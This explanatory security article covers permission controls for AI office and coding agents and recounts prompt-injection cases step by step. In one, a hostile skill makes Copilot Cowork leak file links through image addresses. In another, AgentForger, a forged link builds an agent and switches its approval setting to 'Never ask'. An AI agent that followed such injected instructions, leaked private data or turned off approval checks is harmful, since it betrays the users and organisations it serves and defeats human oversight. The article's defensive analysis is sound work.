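Only an owner can remove someone from a Lockdown Mode role. OpenAI describes a per-chat switch only for personal and self-serve Business accounts.

For many apps, administrators can permit reading and writing separately. They can also decide what happens when an app gains new actions. The strictest option, "Disable new actions", affects only actions added later, so an administrator who selects it still has to review the actions that are already on.

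### How OpenAI ranks read and write actions

OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the effect of each action. It lists these as high risk and recommends against them:

- any read or write action in an untrusted app
- write actions in a trusted app if outsiders might see the result, or if the administrator can't tell who will see it

The medium-risk group includes reading from a trusted app, searching an index that an administrator manages, and writing in a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result. OpenAI considers such writing riskier than reading. The list has no low-risk group.

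Even reading from an untrusted app is high risk, because a read action sends a query to the app's operator, and an injected instruction can put a client's name in that query. A trusted app's operator presumably isn't the attacker, so the danger is instead that the app's reply brings more private data into the chat, which another action could then send out.

### A reply that the customer can read

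Suppose a software company puts its support staff in a Lockdown Mode role but allows two apps it trusts. Staff can use ChatGPT to read files in Google Drive and to read and write in the company's ticket tracker. Customers can log in to the tracker and see replies to their own tickets.

1. A customer attaches a log file to a ticket. An employee uploads the file to ChatGPT and asks what went wrong, which Lockdown Mode permits.
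2. Hidden text in the file makes the model look up the prices that other customers pay. The employee has the right to read that document, so Drive returns it.
3. The model posts the prices as a reply to the ticket. The role permits this write action.
4. The customer opens the ticket and reads the prices.

No request goes to a server that the customer controls, so the limits on browsing, images and downloads make no difference. A network allowlist wouldn't help either, because the company has to permit the tracker's address.

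The administrator could stop ChatGPT from writing to the tracker, but staff would then have to paste in its replies themselves. A milder option is the "Allow read actions" approval setting, which lets ChatGPT read without asking but makes it ask before it changes anything. This works only if the employee notices the prices in the draft. If the tracker offers internal notes as a separate action, the administrator could permit only those.

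It can also be hard to tell who will see a result. An entry in an employee's own calendar looks private, but the calendar service may email it to any guest the agent adds. A document that only colleagues can read today may become visible to a client next month if someone shares its folder.

### From organisations to personal accounts

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers. OpenAI said the mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts. According to Help Net Security, this included the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

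For almost sixteen weeks, a freelance journalist with a personal account could not turn on Lockdown Mode at any price, even if their sources were in danger. The main restrictions have been free since June, although OpenAI still says that availability depends on the account and the rollout.

The controls over apps still differ by plan. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new apps and the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides are generally off until an administrator enables them, while in ChatGPT Business they are on by default. OpenAI offers role-specific app access and its Compliance Platform, which can record what apps did, only to larger organisations. A small firm on the Business plan therefore starts with more apps enabled and has fewer ways to restrict or inspect them.

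### Claude's file creation

Anthropic used subscriptions to decide who got a risky capability first. In September 2025 it launched a feature that let Claude create spreadsheets, presentations and other files by running code in a sandbox with internet access. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced a preview for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, with Pro to follow within weeks. Anthropic warned that the feature could put data at risk and told users to monitor their chats closely. Underhill (2025), in *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker's Playground*, quotes Willison's objection that this advice was "unfairly outsourcing the problem" to users.

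On 21 October Anthropic made the feature generally available on paid plans and added controls over network access. Free users got it in February 2026, and Product Compass' *Claude shipping calendar* dates the change to 11 February. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* reports that free users gained connectors to services such as Slack and Notion at the same time. A free account could therefore combine private data from those services with a sandbox that had network access.

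Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes the current settings. The last column of the table also draws on Anthropic's help pages about sharing.

| Account | Network access for code by default | Who can change it | Public sharing of chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | On, for approved sources | The user | Blocked if the chat contains files from this feature |
| Team | Unclear | An organisation owner | Blocked |
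| Enterprise | Off for new organisations | An organisation owner | Blocked |

Anthropic's page contradicts itself on the Team default. It describes network access as off in one passage and as on for package managers only in another, so a Team owner should check the actual setting. Owners can choose no network access, package managers only, package managers plus named domains, or almost the whole internet. The approved domains still include `api.anthropic.com`, which the attacks on Claude's sandboxes used to send out the stolen files.

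An attacker could trick Claude into sending data to an outside server, and Anthropic says that turning network access off "eliminates this risk entirely". On the same page, Anthropic notes that Model Context Protocol connections keep working even with network access off. An owner who turns it off but permits a connector that can post to a customer's ticket still has the problem described above.

The sharing rules address a different risk, that a person publishes a chat without remembering everything in it. A shared link shows every message up to the point of sharing. On Team and Enterprise, users can share chats only with colleagues by default, but an administrator can allow invitations to specific outsiders. Anthropic's *Publish and share artifacts* describes a similar default for artifacts, the documents and small applications that Claude makes, which stay inside the organisation unless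 an owner permits outside sharing.

Enterprise customers also get finer controls. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, an Enterprise organisation can use custom roles to give code execution and file creation only to some groups, while a Team organisation has to turn a capability on or off for everyone. Cowork sessions in the cloud are on by default for Team and off by default for Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. In November 2026 Anthropic added a security centre and more access controls, which its *Release notes* list for Enterprise only.

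### The limits of gating by account

The gradual release of Claude's file creation limited exposure for a while, because free users did not yet have the feature when Rehberger reported the upload flaw in October 2025. But Anthropic seems to have given them the feature before fixing the flaw, since Oasis Security reported the same weakness in March 2026. Engadget suggests a commercial reason for the timing, which is OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Limiting a feature to paying subscribers is a weak safety measure if the company lifts the limit for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

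The number of exposed accounts is also a poor measure of the possible harm, because companies and individuals on expensive plans got file creation first, and they probably had more confidential material than the average free user.

Administrative control is a stronger argument for gating. One owner can protect a thousand employees who would never have found the setting themselves, and an employee in a Lockdown Mode role can't turn the protection off, even if they try to follow instructions on a web page to do so. People without an administrator have to know about the risk and change their own settings. Those on cheaper plans may also lack the finer controls.

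Gating a capability by account doesn't prevent its misuse in accounts that have it. The software checks whether the support employee may read Drive and reply to tickets, but not whether the request came from the employee or from a sentence in a customer's log file. An injected instruction can therefore make the agent use any capability enabled on the account, including those the current task doesn't need.

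Roles can't be changed quickly enough to suit each task. In ChatGPT, only an owner can assign them, and a change can take up to five minutes to apply. An employee's role therefore has to cover everything their job requires, even if each task needs only one app. An organisation could instead give staff separate accounts for reading strangers' files and for working with confidential documents. That would have prevented the leak in the ticket example, but staff would have to switch accounts whenever a customer's problem required an internal document.

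## Broad standing permissions: Copilot Cowork and ChatGPT Workspace Agents

Users usually connect an app to an agent once. This creates a standing permission, which the agent can reuse without asking for approval again. The agent can then read the user's mail every morning without a new login, but it also already has that access if it follows an injected instruction. In 2026, researchers showed this with office agents from Microsoft and OpenAI.

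### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork sends email, posts in Teams, schedules meetings and edits documents. It runs largely on Anthropic's Claude models but is a separate product from Claude Cowork and works in Microsoft's cloud instead of on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Application card* describes two main limits. Cowork can access only what the user can access, and it shows a preview and waits for approval before a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism".

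PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) linked to on 26 May, describes an exception in which Cowork immediately sent any message whose only recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this. The exception sounds reasonable because a message sent only to the user should reveal nothing to anyone else.

In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill found online. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and 5 of this one's 81 lines were hostile. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork loaded the skill and collected download links for the user's recent files. It then sent the user a Teams message containing images, with those links embedded in the image addresses. Opening the message triggered requests for the images, which delivered the links to the attacker's server. The links were pre-authenticated,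 so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in.

| Permission | Why it seemed harmless | What it added to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging the user without approval | Nobody else receives the message | The attacker's content reached Teams unchecked |
| Loading outside images when a message opens | Mail and chat programs commonly do this | Teams sent a request to the attacker's server |
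| Creating file links that need no login | The agent can only create them for files the user may open | A short link gave access to a whole file |

Blocking outside images would have stopped this attack. Removing the download links would only have reduced the damage, because the agent could still have copied text from the files into the image addresses. Like Hardy's capability, a pre-authenticated link carries its own permission to open the file, but it is also plain text, so the model can paste it anywhere.

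The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, in which Cowork chose automatically between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Opus 4.7. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same skill leaked more files, because the model searched more thoroughly for the week's documents. Cowork's activity log listed the Teams message but did not show its hostile content. Users can also schedule a weekly recap, which would repeat the leak unsupervised.

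PromptArmor presented this as a design risk, not a specific bug, and its report mentions no fix. Microsoft doesn't seem to have replied publicly. A June version of Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* says Cowork asks before sending an email and mentions no exception for emails to the user's own address. Microsoft may have removed the exception, or the page may never have covered it. An administrator can check whether the exception still exists by asking Cowork to send a harmless test email to their own address.

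Microsoft did respond to a separate flaw that let code in Cowork's sandbox communicate with outside servers. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, the company received a report of the flaw on 24 June 2026 and confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. Until then, pressing the stop button did not reliably end an attack, because background programs kept running.

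Cowork is also limited by the user's own permissions, but these are often broader than they sound. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Cowork inherits forgotten Teams memberships, sites open to the whole organisation and files shared through public links. An employee may never look at most of this material, but an agent can search all of it in one task. The guide recommends regular access reviews and restricting sensitive sites to named groups.

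Administrators can also block downloads from a SharePoint site, which prevents Cowork from getting the download links. Users can then view the files only in a browser, and cannot print or sync them, or open them in apps such as Word and Excel. These limits are probably acceptable for payroll records but not for a team's working documents.

### AgentForger

In Copilot Cowork, the attacker had to work with the approval rules Microsoft had set, but in ChatGPT, an attacker could create a new agent and choose the rules.

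Employees build Workspace Agents by describing a task to ChatGPT. The agents connect to apps such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and can run on a schedule. The employee normally reviews the configuration, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could include the description, and that the builder started acting on it as soon as the page loaded. Zenity named the flaw AgentForger. It is a kind of cross-site request forgery, in which a link or web page makes the victim's browser send a request that a site accepts because the victim is logged in. The victim needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one app already connected to ChatGPT. One click then led to these steps:

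1. The builder created an agent and attached apps that the victim had connected earlier. No consent screen appeared, because the victim had already given consent for other uses.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and set up staggered hourly schedules, so that the agent ran every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which was not a dry run and acted on the victim's real accounts.

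The agent then checked the victim's inbox for orders from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The victim didn't have to open ChatGPT again.

The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how Zenity used this agent to find employees' pay data, a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs, and a database password that somebody had posted in Slack. Zenity also used the agent to send colleagues a link to a fake login page from the victim's Teams account. That message relied on the colleagues' trust in the sender and needed no stolen secret.

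Network restrictions do little to stop such an agent from leaking data, because any allowlist has to permit the email service the agent uses to read and send mail. The attacker's instructions arrive through that service, and the stolen data leaves through it in an ordinary message from the victim's mailbox to the attacker. As in ShadowLeak, the employer's own network filters probably detect none of this.

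The recipient's email address plays the same role here as the attacker's API key did in the attacks on Claude's sandboxes. A useful check therefore has to run where it can read that address, either in the agent's email tool or in the email service.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to The Decoder, OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions. Zenity made the flaw public on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

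The fix closes the route into the builder, but Zenity also identified a second cause, which was that instructions in ordinary language could change security settings, including the one meant to require a person's approval. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder says whether OpenAI has changed this. If it hasn't, anyone who finds another way to put text into the builder could repeat the remaining steps.

Some organisations were not exposed because they had never turned Workspace Agents on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says the feature was off by default for Enterprise workspaces at launch.

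### Excessive agency and the Rule of Two

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that can do damage because they have more power than their work requires, and it identifies three sources. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the task doesn't need, and excessive permissions if those tools can reach more data or systems than the task needs. It has excessive autonomy if it can take consequential actions without an independent check.

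| Source | Copilot Cowork | AgentForger |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A recap could include outside images and file links that needed no login | The builder could change approval settings, set schedules and publish |
| Permissions | The agent had the user's access across Microsoft 365 | The new agent reused apps the victim had connected for other purposes |
| Autonomy | Messages to the user went out without approval | The agent ran every five minutes and never asked before using Outlook |

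For Cowork, reducing functionality would have inconvenienced users the least, because few people need a weekly recap to load pictures from an unknown website, but many need it to read their documents.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a test that designers can apply before they release an agent. Within one session, the agent should have no more than two of these properties:

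- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers harmful changes, such as deleting a file.

Cowork had all three properties, since it read a stranger's skill, opened private files and sent messages. Microsoft had added supervision, as the rule requires, but exempted messages to the user, presumably because it didn't regard them as external communication. The agent in AgentForger also had all three, and the builder switched off its supervision. The rule correctly identifies both designs as risky, but it protects users only if designers classify every action correctly and keep the approval settings out of the agent's reach.

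Sometimes a designer can remove one of the properties without losing much. Cowork could have shown the recap in its own chat instead of sending a message, as long as the chat blocked outside images. Similarly, in an OpenAI guide to building a sales agent, the agent can return its briefing in ChatGPT instead of emailing it if the workspace restricts write actions.

An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. If an agent reads strangers' documents and edits a public website, an injected instruction could make it publish false information even if it has no access to private data.

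### Human approval as the remedy

The Rule of Two relies on supervision for the most dangerous combination, so it matters how well people supervise. In the study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

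Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

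If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The combined rate would have been 89.6%, hardly better than auto mode alone. A real reviewer might do better after a classifier because there would be fewer requests to read. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

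The testers also were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, a leak hidden in a polite email would be harder to notice than the commands in this study.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can also reject a plan for other reasons, such as poor design, so the gap doesn't only reflect attention to security. Still, it suggests that a product should ask for approval less often, and about decisions that a person can judge.

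Many users avoid the requests by granting standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without the user's approval. Most of those rules allowed either any shell command or a program such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, so the classifier still checks those commands. But Claude Code goes back to asking the user if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and Claude can't make progress.

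### The 720-attempt test

According to the same article, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to injected instructions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its comparable Auto-review mode. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

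This result reflects the models more than auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, or about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The effect of such a safeguard is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own reviewer, but that reviewer is a different product from auto mode.

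Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones, as a determined attacker would. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and ten repeats of one scenario provide less information than ten different attacks. Apollo Research separately built synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the miss rate in normal use.

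Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but asked for independent confirmation of the injection result. He doubted that any classifier could stop an attack in which an ordinary-looking setup step installs a malicious package.

Later that month Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs after a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three variants five times each. Willison (2026) later added a correction that these attacks were not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. The finding doesn't contradict the 720-attempt result but shows that it covers only part of the danger.

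According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature, not a security guarantee. He recommends a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials inside it. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command.

All of this evidence concerns coding. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but the published data covers only Claude Code. A dangerous shell command often looks dangerous on its own, but an email with a price list attached can be routine or a serious leak, depending on who receives it.

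The two office agents would also have needed a better-designed approval step. If Cowork had asked before sending the recap, a normal preview might have shown a harmless-looking message and hidden the image addresses. If the preview had loaded the images, the leak would have happened before the user answered, as it did in Notion. A safe preview would show every outside address as text and load nothing.

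In AgentForger, the user could not refuse anything because approval requests had been switched off. Approval settings should change only when the user clicks a control that the model cannot operate.

### Narrower permissions

Separating read and write access is the simplest way for an organisation to reduce the damage from an attack, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. An agent that prepares a daily briefing needs to read mail and calendars but not to send anything, so its connection should not include permission to send. For Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor suggests blocking plugins that can write to outside services. The user then has to copy the agent's work into those services by hand, which is fine for one summary a day but tedious for fifty customer replies.

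PromptArmor also wants organisations to forbid "Don't ask again" for write actions in Cowork. Microsoft already limits that choice to the current conversation, which sensibly keeps it from becoming a standing permission. A complete ban is harder to recommend, because it adds approval requests and Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack in May, since Cowork didn't require approval for messages to the user.

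Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen access remains useful. In the Cowork attack, the agent created the file links while it wrote the recap, but they reached the attacker only when the user opened the message. If the links had expired after ten minutes, a user who opened Teams an hour later would have leaked only expired links, though one who opened the message immediately would still have leaked the files.

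The system could issue a scheduled agent a new credential for each run, valid only for that run and the apps it needs. This would not have stopped the agent in AgentForger, because the system would have issued credentials to it too. An expiry date on the user's original consent would have helped more. If the victim had connected Slack for one project in March and that consent had lapsed in April, the builder could not have attached Slack in June. However, expiring consent would also make useful agents stop working until somebody renewed their access.

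Fixed recipients prevent an agent from emailing data to an address the attacker chooses. The administrator lists the permitted addresses in the email tool or the email service, where the model can't edit them. In the invoice example, that list would contain only the accountant. Such a list would have stopped the AgentForger agent from emailing its results to the attacker, but not from sending the fake login page to colleagues over Teams. The list also has to cover less obvious recipient fields, such as the participants in a calendar invitation. The Decoder reports that Zenity tested an invitation that included an attacker-controlled participant.

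The Cowork attack shows that fixing the recipient isn't enough. The message went only to the user, but the data still reached the attacker when Teams loaded the images. The same tool should also send plain text, or at least remove outside images and links that open files without a login.

New agents should also start without the permissions their creator has granted elsewhere, much as Notion's Custom Agents do. The builder in AgentForger could attach Outlook because the victim had previously connected Outlook to ChatGPT. If each new agent had required separate consent for each app, the attack would have stopped at a consent screen the victim had no reason to expect.

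Separate consent adds work for an employee building an agent that uses six apps, and some people will approve all six requests without reading them. But employees create agents far less often than agents send messages, so these requests would be rarer than the ones Anthropic's testers learned to ignore. The consent screen should show the new agent's name, what it may read and change, and whether it will run on a schedule.
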